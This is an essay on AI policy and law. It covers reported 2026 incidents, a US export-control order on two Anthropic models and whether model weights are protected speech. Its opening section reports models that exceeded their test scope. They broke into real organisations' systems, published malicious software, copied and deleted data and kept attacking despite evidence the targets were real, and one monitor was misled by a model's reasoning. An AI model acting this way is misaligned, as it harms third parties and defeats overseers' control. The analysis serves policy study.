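In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment it had believed was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the models reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January. Meta also disclosed an incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos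 5 internet access during a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

Anthropic's four incidents all began as hacking exercises in which a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. The instructions said there was no internet connection, but a setup error had left the environment online. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another incident, a model mistook a real company for a fictional one with a similar name, copied its users' data and deleted records.

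Woodward and Rogoyski object to news reports that described OpenAI's models as having "gone rogue". The models had been told to find a way through a computer system, and they did. In their view the failures were human, because people had switched off the safeguards and had not isolated the environment.

Anthropic at first took a similar view of its own incidents but revised it after further experiments (Anthropic, 2026). Its researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and added evidence that the systems were real. The model generally kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic found no sign that the models had hidden what they did, worked together or pursued goals of their own.

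Proper isolation would have prevented these four incidents, so Woodward and Rogoyski are right about the immediate cause. But their account leaves out how the models responded to signs that they were harming real organisations, signs that would have made a competent human security tester stop.

Neither classification fits a program that behaves like this well. Conventional software follows steps that a programmer wrote, and even a computer worm, which spreads by itself, uses methods that its author chose. A model given a goal can find a route that nobody planned. A flask of nerve agent can leak, but the substance does not look for a way out as a model can, and an engineer can calculate how strong the flask has to be. Monitoring a model can also fail in a way that a leak detector cannot. Anthropic found that one of its monitoring programs would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it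 read the model's reasoning and treated the claim that the systems were simulated as true.

Model weights are as inert as any other file. The danger depends on what instructions, tools and network access people give the model when they run it. FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) argues more broadly that AI risks come from interactions among capabilities, institutions and infrastructure, whereas older arms-control rules dealt with separate technologies.

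A licence to possess models would not have prevented any of these incidents, since the organisations running the tests would all have qualified for one. Laws against harmful use would not have been enough either, because hacking laws mostly punish people who break in knowingly, and no person had decided to attack these victims. Rules on isolating and monitoring running models might have helped. Open weights make the problem harder to study. Anthropic found the first three of its incidents by scanning about 141,000 records of its own hacking tests, but no one has comparable records for a model that thousands of people run privately.

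### Resilience or nonproliferation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not try to keep powerful models in a few hands. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue for resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it. They doubt that nonproliferation can work, because many organisations know how to build capable models and the cost keeps falling. Enforcement would therefore have to become harsher every year. Nonproliferation would also leave society dependent on one barrier, with little protection if someone leaked a model's weights.

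Narayanan and Kapoor add that a model often cannot detect whether a request is harmful. The same persuasive email can be marketing or an attempt to steal a password, depending on who sends it and why. They would therefore put the main defences elsewhere, such as in email filters or checks on people who order biological materials. Defenders can use AI too. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that programs for finding software flaws have been far faster than people for years. These programs are free and have become mainly defensive tools.

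Amodei worries about people who want to kill on a large scale but do not know how. He argues that few people have both the skill to make a biological weapon and the wish to use one, because someone with a doctorate in virology usually has a career and a lot to lose. A sufficiently capable model could give the skill to people who already have the motive. In simplified form:

expected attacks = number of serious attempts × chance that each one succeeds

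Laboratory trials measure only how likely an attempt is to succeed. If a model made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed and led five times as many people to try, the expected number of successful attacks would be seven times as high. Nobody has a good estimate of how many more people would try. Amodei concedes that most people motivated to attack might lack the patience for months of work, or might not want to use a disease, but he calls this "very flimsy protection".

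*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* quotes him as saying that biological defence lags behind attack because pathogens spread on their own, while defence requires detection, vaccination and treatment. A software company can fix a flaw once and send the repair to millions of computers, but somebody has to manufacture every dose of a vaccine and give it to a person.

The evidence on hacking mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Attacks by models are often easy to notice and have relied largely on weaknesses that defenders know how to fix. But resilience has to be built. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that restricting the best models may help in the short run.

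In biology, the two sides are partly talking about different stages of an attack. Before a pathogen is released, the attacker has the harder task, as the failures in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial illustrate. After release, Amodei's asymmetry applies in full. The case for resilience is strongest at the early stages, because defenders can still deny an attacker the materials. In practice, this defence has been weak. Amodei cites a study in which 36 of 38 DNA suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, and when he wrote in January 2026, no federal rule required American suppliers to check their orders. Narayanan and Kapoor say that existing protections against bioterrorism will also work against attackers who use AI. That is true only of protections that are in place, and they describe the US government as bad at this kind of work.

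Other critics reject more of their argument. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by forecasters at AI Futures Project, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy and that people can keep it safe through control alone, without also giving it the right goals. *AI is not normal technology* identifies biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intentions, a speculative risk. They expected a system that took its instructions too literally to fail early tests, long before anyone trusted it with important work. The 2026 incidents also count against that prediction. Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious, and it took seven months to discover the January incident. But the models were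 still trying to complete the exercises they had been given, and ordinary precautions would have stopped them. The incidents were far from a disaster, and they fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that good security also protects against misaligned AI.

The two sides agree on a good deal, including that DNA suppliers should screen orders. In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei opposed a ban on open weights and called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Narayanan and Kapoor consider voluntary pre-release tests fairly mild, but they object to giving governments lasting power over which models companies may publish. The two sides would therefore still disagree about what should happen if a test showed that a model could help an amateur make a contagious virus. Requiring government permission to publish is easiest to defend in that case, because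 nobody could recall either the virus or the weights. The test would have to measure what people can do in a laboratory with the model's help. All 13 open-weight models that Reflection AI examined already beat the median expert on written questions about dangerous pathogens, so a rule based on those scores would cover all of them.

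## What happened when a running model was put under export control?

In June 2026 the US government required export licences for two AI models that customers were already using. No law required developers to ask permission before releasing a model, so the Commerce Department used export law, which covers goods, software and technical information that go to foreigners. One of the models, Claude Fable 5, had been on sale for three days when it went offline for almost three weeks. The government lifted the order before any court decided whether it was legal.

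### How American export law sorts items

The Export Administration Regulations cover civilian and dual-use items. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations divide items into physical goods, software and "technology", which means information necessary to develop, produce or use something. The drawings for a jet engine are technology, and so is an engineer's spoken explanation of them.

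BIS gives sensitive items a five-character code, the export control classification number or ECCN. In 4E091, for example, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, while D would stand for software. An exporter uses the code and the destination to work out whether a sale needs a licence. Most everyday products have no code of their own and can go to most countries without a licence.

BIS can also require a licence because of the buyer or the intended use, such as work for a foreign military. To act quickly, it can send one company an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

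BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include any shipment or transmission out of the United States. It also includes the deemed export, which is the release of technology or source code (the text that programmers write) to a foreign person inside the country. American citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, so a company in California can let a foreign employee run a controlled program but may need a licence to show that employee how it works.

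The regulations do not cover published technology and software. Material counts as published if the public can get it and is free to pass it on, so a journal article or a freely downloadable program normally needs no licence.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

The Biden administration added model weights to the list on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The addition was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned chips. Under the new number 4E091, a company needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model anywhere in the world if training had taken more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Researchers often estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

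training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model that used a trillion parameters on each of 20 trillion tokens would come out just above the threshold:

6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26

The model would fall below the threshold if it had half as many parameters. The threshold therefore measured the size of the training run, and only indirectly what the model could do.

Published weights were exempt. The practical reason, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), is that nobody can contain a model's distribution after publication. Oddly, this meant a developer might need a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but could post the same file for everyone without one.

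Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule (Faegre Drinker, *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, 2025). Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. BIS promised a formal notice and a replacement, and told its officials not to enforce the old requirements in the meantime (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*). Developers therefore never had to comply with 4E091. Even if enforced, it would have restricted the movement of weights but not ordinary customers' use of a hosted model.

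### From launch to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws.

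Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The restriction also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, adds that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

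Americans could legally have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. Three days later, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what tests the order was based on, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

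On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, while Fable 5 stayed offline. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the risks of the models reaching the wrong hands, and that Lutnick considered the safeguards appropriate. He kept the right to change the requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

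The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for the rest of its Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce".

### The dispute over the jailbreak

David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that was serious enough to make Fable 5 work as a cyberweapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that they issued the export order reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused.

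Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem, a technique that amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that people already knew about. Before the launch, American and British government testers and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so recalling models because of them would halt nearly all new releases.

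Anthropic later repeated the Amazon experiment on other models, and several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who had reviewed the findings and thought the Amazon team was "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI".

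This is good evidence that the tasks in the report were not uniquely dangerous. It does not show whether the same trick could also have worked on tasks that only Fable 5 could do, which would have been a better reason for alarm. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the milder interpretation, but it also said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a problem.

The eventual fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary debugging. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which was one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities and reproduced the exploit. For the behaviour in the Amazon report, the fix therefore mostly changed which model would answer. It would matter more if an attacker used the technique for a task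 Opus 4.8 couldn't do.

The two sides had no agreed way to measure how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs, and how easily other people could find it. By Anthropic's own tests, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. A government would have reason to do the scoring itself, since the companies drafting the scale sell the models.

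### Does answering a prompt release the model?

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows an "is informed" letter if an item poses an unacceptable risk of ending up in military-intelligence work for certain countries, including China and Russia.

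Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give that worry some basis in fact. But it knows of no earlier case in which Commerce used these grounds to demand a licence for every foreign person, whatever the country or purpose. Concern about Chinese military intelligence is a weak reason to deny access to a programmer in Canada. The House members also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the law requires for emerging technologies.

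Both provisions apply only if there is an export. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things a control on a model might cover, and the law fits some of them much better than others.

| What the control covers | Who needs a licence | Fit with existing law |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anyone who sends the files abroad or gives foreign employees access to them | Good, since the weights are the technology itself |
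| Particular answers | Anyone who gives a foreigner controlled technical information | Arguable, depending on the answer |
| Any use of the running model | The developer, for every foreign user | Poor, since users never receive the model |

A customer sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, without seeing the weights, the architecture or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily count as a release, and that potential access to technology does not count because it does not reveal the technology. On this reading, using Fable 5 does not release the model, just as flying on an aircraft does not release its design.

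BIS had also taken this position on cloud services, in which customers run software on a provider's computers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that remote use of software is not an export if the provider does not transfer technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website when Lutnick sent his letter. In January 2026 the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power under existing law. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt. The opinions were BIS's reading of its own rules, and companies had built their businesses on that reading.

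Commerce's best counterargument is that selling a model's answers gives away part of the technology, because rivals can use the answers for distillation. Harvard Law Review responds that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though people can reverse engineer it to recover something like the source code. The possibility of extracting a technology is therefore not enough to count as a release.

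The comparison is imperfect because the exemption for object code applies inside the United States, while sending the same program abroad is an export. Distillation is also already happening, judging by the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba over three months. But that volume is also an argument against the order, since a customer who asked Claude 100 questions a day would need more than 4,000 years to match it. A limit on bulk querying, or a ban on particular companies, would address distillation without affecting that customer.

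Commerce could also have argued that some answers are themselves controlled technology. Just Security gives the example of a user in a restricted country who might ask an American model for missile guidance code. Sending that answer abroad would be an export even if the model stayed where it was. This argument is sound for such an answer, but Lutnick's letter named two models and no kinds of answer, and it did not identify any controlled item that their output would help someone build. Almost all of their output is unrelated to any controlled item. Some of what defenders ask for could also fall under the exemption for disclosing vulnerabilities, which BIS adopted after the intrusion-software dispute.

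Sanctions law is better suited to services than export control is, and the Treasury already uses it to restrict the supply of some cloud services to Russia. However, the main sanctions statute exempts "informational materials", and a model's answers may qualify. Any control on answers would also face free-speech objections.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in the federal court in Washington and asked the judge to cancel the order. It claimed, among other things, that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that the company also planned to seek an injunction to stop enforcement while the case was pending.

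Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

So no judge decided whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export. BIS's old opinions suggest that it isn't, but Lutnick assumed in his letter that it is, so other providers of AI services have to guess. The same could happen again, because a three-week order can do a lot of damage to a business and still end before a court rules on it.

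### What the order achieved

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), who oppose the order, accept in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that a model as capable as Mythos could give a hostile actor real advantages against banks and infrastructure if its safeguards failed. Mythos 5's break-ins during tests support this view. If the jailbreak had been as serious as Sacks said, the shutdown would have taken the model away from every attacker at once, which no government could do with published weights.

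A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, but the order did not apply to Americans. It stopped them only because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have complied in full and still left the flaw open to American hackers.

Attackers could also still use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which is why Cody argues that the order did little for security. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* reports that GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated company attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Cody puts GPT-5.5's result at one in ten, but the difference means little with so few attempts. Both compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview, which is older than Mythos 5, so they do not show that attackers had an equal substitute for Mythos 5. The argument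 that attackers had alternatives is stronger for Fable 5, if Anthropic is right that the jailbreak exposed only what a weaker model could already do.

The restriction on Mythos 5 is the hardest part to justify, because the reported flaw was in Fable 5's safeguards, and Mythos 5 had fewer of those by design. Its main protection was that Anthropic chose who could use it. Lutnick came close to accepting this on 26 June, when he let Mythos 5 return first because the government knew who its users were.

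### What it cost defenders and allies

Those users were mostly defenders. Cody says Glasswing had identified over 10,000 serious vulnerabilities before the shutdown. Mythos 5 was three days old by then, so nearly all of that work must have come from earlier models, which Anthropic did not withdraw. The partners lost an improvement to their tools for at least two weeks. If open-weight models are about four months behind on hacking, two weeks is more than a tenth of the time defenders have before attackers can download something similar.

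Allied countries had less say. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in those countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but British customers lost access along with everyone else. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the order as part of a shift towards treating access to such models as a matter of national security, decided out of public view. The immediate damage was probably modest, since most successful computer break-ins still exploit basic mistakes that can be fixed without a frontier model. The risk will grow if national defences come to depend on models that another government can switch off.

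Graylin and Rosenwasser think the order's lasting harm is a loss of trust that pushes foreign customers towards Chinese open-weight models. They note that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, and that the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model "without the risk of export controls". Z.ai must have trained its model well before 12 June, so only its marketing could have been a response. They also cite Chinese open-weight models' share of use on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, which rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% among the leading models in 2026. That rise began long before the order. The order gave American companies' competitors a good sales argument, but there is little evidence yet of how many customers it persuaded.

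They also overstate the effect on staff, saying that the order locked most of the American laboratories' engineers out of their own best models because up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born. Many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, and the order did not apply to them. Rozenshtein is more careful, saying that the order could have kept out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw. Anthropic's foreign employees had to wait two weeks for an exemption.

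### Services and shipped goods

An exporter can check the buyer and address before shipping a good. Oak Ridge can make these checks for the nuclear simulation program MCNP because few people request a copy. Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, and they could send requests at any time. Lutnick's letter required individual licences, but BIS handles only tens of thousands of applications a year for the whole economy.

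Reddie describes the export as access to a capability rather than possession of a technology. Control then depends on monitoring how people use the model, which only the provider can do. He worries that this lets companies decide who can use strategically important technology, even though their commercial interests may conflict with the public's.

A service is also much easier to withdraw than a machine. The government can seldom recover a machine after an exporter ships it, but Anthropic turned off two models worldwide within hours and later turned them on again. This power is useful in a real emergency, though it also makes a mistaken order far more disruptive than a refused licence for a single shipment.

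According to Sacks, officials wanted a product recall, in which Anthropic would fix the model or take it off the market. Export law is badly designed for that because it regulates items by where they are going and who will get them, has no standard for deciding whether a product is safe enough to sell, and doesn't cover domestic customers. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law, and Rozenshtein argues that Congress needs to create one.

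BIS had a narrower option within export law, a temporary category numbered 0Y521 for items it has not yet classified. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could have used it to publish the technical features that concern the government, so that every developer would know which models needed a licence. That would have answered the complaint about unequal treatment, but not the doubt about whether giving access to a model counts as an export.

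The administration relied on negotiation instead. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, without any export order. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and a broader system of government review followed. Early access alone would not have prevented the June shutdown. CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, points out that the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release. The US government still pulled it three days after launch. Customers could rely on such a review only if it also limited when the government can reverse its decision.

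## Is publishing model weights protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and American courts have applied it to some computer code. If weights are software, their developer can argue that requiring a licence to publish them is unconstitutional. The owner of an anthrax culture cannot make this argument, because keeping or mailing a pathogen is conduct rather than speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is still unclear whether weights are speech.

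If publishing model weights is protected speech, the government has to justify stopping their release. An inconclusive safety test would then count against the government rather than the developer.

### Scrutiny and prior restraint

A judge first asks whether the First Amendment covers publishing model weights. If it does, the government can still win, depending on the kind of rule and how good the government's reasons for it are.

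| Standard | When courts use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | The activity is not speech | A rational link to a legitimate aim |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The rule targets what something does and affects speech only incidentally | An important aim unrelated to suppressing expression, and no more restriction of speech than the aim requires |
| Strict scrutiny | The rule depends on what the speech says | A compelling aim, and no less restrictive way to achieve it |

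The usual test for intermediate scrutiny comes from a 1968 case about a man who burned his draft card in protest. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the government had a practical reason for wanting people to keep their cards, whatever message he meant to send.

Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are court orders or licensing rules that stop speech before publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he would have allowed an injunction only if publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

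If weights are speech, requiring a licence to publish them is a prior restraint. The government could avoid that by punishing developers after publication, but nobody could recall the weights by then. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. It calls classifying AI research as secret a "classic" prior restraint and limiting model releases an "administrative" one. If this is right, the government would find it much harder to suppress a paper on training methods than a file of weights, even though the methods also help rivals catch up.

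### Three rulings on code

Daniel Bernstein, the graduate student who challenged the encryption controls, wanted to publish an algorithm called Snuffle. The State Department required a licence for both his academic paper and his source code. In 1999 he won 2–1 before a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a regional federal appeals court. The panel held that encryption source code, as cryptographers use it, is expressive because it lets them state ideas precisely and check each other's work. It expressed no opinion on object code, the version a computer runs, because it had no evidence about how people might use object code for expression.

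The panel also held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion and lacked adequate safeguards. But the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, which became moot before the rehearing. The opinion therefore has no legal force, although Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, notes that other courts have often cited it.

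In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read either. The holding is broader than the one in *Bernstein* because the court did not require evidence that anyone used the code expressively. But the court sent the case back for intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

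*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit held that instructions to a computer are never speech, but that code can be speech when one programmer shares it with another, even as object code. The court still upheld the ban on distributing the program because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock discs, not any idea it conveyed.

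The EFF, a digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, argued in June 2026 that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional concerns as the encryption controls. It says the 1990s cases established that "code is speech". That summary is too broad, because *Corley* allowed the government to restrict even code that programmers could read. The EFF also accepts that AI's cybersecurity risks may justify limited regulation.

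### Files for 3D-printed guns

The company Defense Distributed publishes files for 3D-printing guns, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. In 2013 the State Department told it to take files offline under arms export rules. The company asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would let it publish while the case continued. The Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal of that order in 2016 because the possible harm to national security would be permanent, while the company's loss would be temporary. The court did not decide whether the files were speech. The Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal, according to CertPool's *Defense Distributed v. Department of State*.

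In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give digital instructions for printing a gun to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed manufacturer. Defense Distributed challenged that law too and lost in the Third Circuit in February 2026. Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote for the court that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. Judges must consider the facts of each case, such as what kind of code it is, who is sending it to whom, its purpose, and what it communicates.

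Krause rejected the comparison with musical scores because playing music is always expressive, whereas code can make something happen without expressing anything. She also noted that laws against distributing computer viruses are not unconstitutional just because virus writers use code.

Defense Distributed lost because its complaint called the gun files artistic, scientific and political without explaining what each one did or communicated. The trial judge had invited it to add those details, and it declined. The court did not rule out that gun files can be speech, so Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) describes the ruling as good for technology companies seeking protection for their code, provided they can show that it is expressive.

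Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more", or only with further signs of expressiveness. New Jersey first chose not to respond, but filed its opposition on 25 November after the Court asked for a response, according to the docket of *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). If the Court took the case and agreed with the company, AI developers could more easily show that the First Amendment covers weights, but they would still have to show that weights communicate something.

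### The hydrogen bomb article

*United States v. Progressive* (1979) is the best precedent for restricting information because it is dangerous. The Progressive, a magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how hydrogen bombs work. Morland had no security clearance and said he had relied on public sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act.

Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide and that only a country with substantial industry could build the bomb. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner, and he found a risk of direct, immediate and irreparable harm. He granted a preliminary injunction, reasoning that a mistaken ban would damage free speech but a mistaken refusal could contribute to nuclear war. The order lasted about six months, until the government dropped the case. No appeals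 court ruled on the injunction, so the decision binds no other judge.

Warren's reasoning would fit a model that could help an amateur make a contagious virus. The case for stopping such a model is in one way stronger, because running it takes far less equipment than building a hydrogen bomb, although making the virus would still take a laboratory. But the evidence would probably be weaker. Warren had sworn statements from senior officials about a specific design, whereas a developer's tests may show only that the developer can't rule out the model giving serious help. A judge could hardly treat that result as proof of direct and immediate harm.

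### Can anyone read weights?

Rozenshtein argues that weights are not speech because they work mainly as instructions to a machine. Even an expert cannot read meaning in the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights, whereas anyone who knows a little Python can follow a short program. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that nobody writes these numbers, because training produces them.

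Numbers that nobody reads can still carry expression. A digital photograph, like a model's weights, is a long list of such numbers, and a ban on sending photographs would plainly restrict speech. But a photograph's file reproduces an image that somebody chose, while a model gives answers that its developers have never seen and may disagree with. Developers do influence those answers through their choice of training data, so a model trained to promote a political party might be a little like a pamphlet. That similarity would not help a free-speech claim much if the government restricted the model for its hacking ability.

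Researchers with the right tools can learn things from weights, and on the reasoning in *Junger* that might be enough to make weights speech. The legal scholar Orin Kerr objected to this reasoning that handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make padlocks speech. The same is true of a virus sample, from which a virologist can learn a great deal. Krause relied on Kerr's argument in the gun case, and it applies at least as well to weights as to gun files.

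The NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* quotes a comment from the Abundance Institute, which says that publishers of weights have a protected speech interest because weights "communicate information to a computer". But *Corley* held that communicating information to a computer is never speech. The institute would do better to argue that developers publish weights for other people to study.

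### Weights as scientific results

Much scientific data, such as the raw output of a DNA sequencer, is unreadable without a computer, but banning its publication would suppress science. Weights are also the result of an experiment, and other researchers need them to check a developer's claims. Rozenshtein replies that even if data is protected, people mostly use weights to run the model, not as a description of the world.

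That is probably true of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI published for people to run. It is less clear for a small model that a university laboratory posts with a paper so that others can repeat its experiments. Under the Third Circuit's test, a court could treat the two releases differently. A large developer could also avoid Defense Distributed's mistake by giving the court evidence from researchers who study its weights.

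Such evidence might persuade a judge that the First Amendment covers the release. Even then, a rule that applies because a model can break into computer networks targets what the weights do, so the judge would probably use intermediate scrutiny, as the court did in *Corley*. The developer could still publish its technical report and source code, though other researchers could not fully check the report without the weights. Giving approved researchers access to them would reduce this limitation.

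### Users and answers

A restriction on weights might also violate the rights of people who want to use the model. Rozenshtein compares the model to a video game, which the government could not ban even if the game's object code is not itself speech. He thinks this argument matters little for weights, since most people use models online and never need the file. But a journalist who runs a model privately to protect a source may have no good substitute for the file.

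Salib, a law professor, argues that the First Amendment protects tools for speech, such as loudspeakers, but less strongly than speech itself. This weaker protection can still be enough to invalidate a law. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used, even though ink and paper express nothing by themselves.

Paradis argued in Lawfare in July 2024 that language models are a form of "pure speech", so restrictions on them should face strict scrutiny. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, thinks most current proposals to regulate AI, such as a ban on AI companions for children, would fail that test because they depend on the content of what a model says. This objection would be stronger against a limit on weights that banned models that "explain how to grow a pathogen" than against one based on trials of what people can do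 in a laboratory with a model's help. The government sometimes wins even under strict review. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist organisations training and expert advice.

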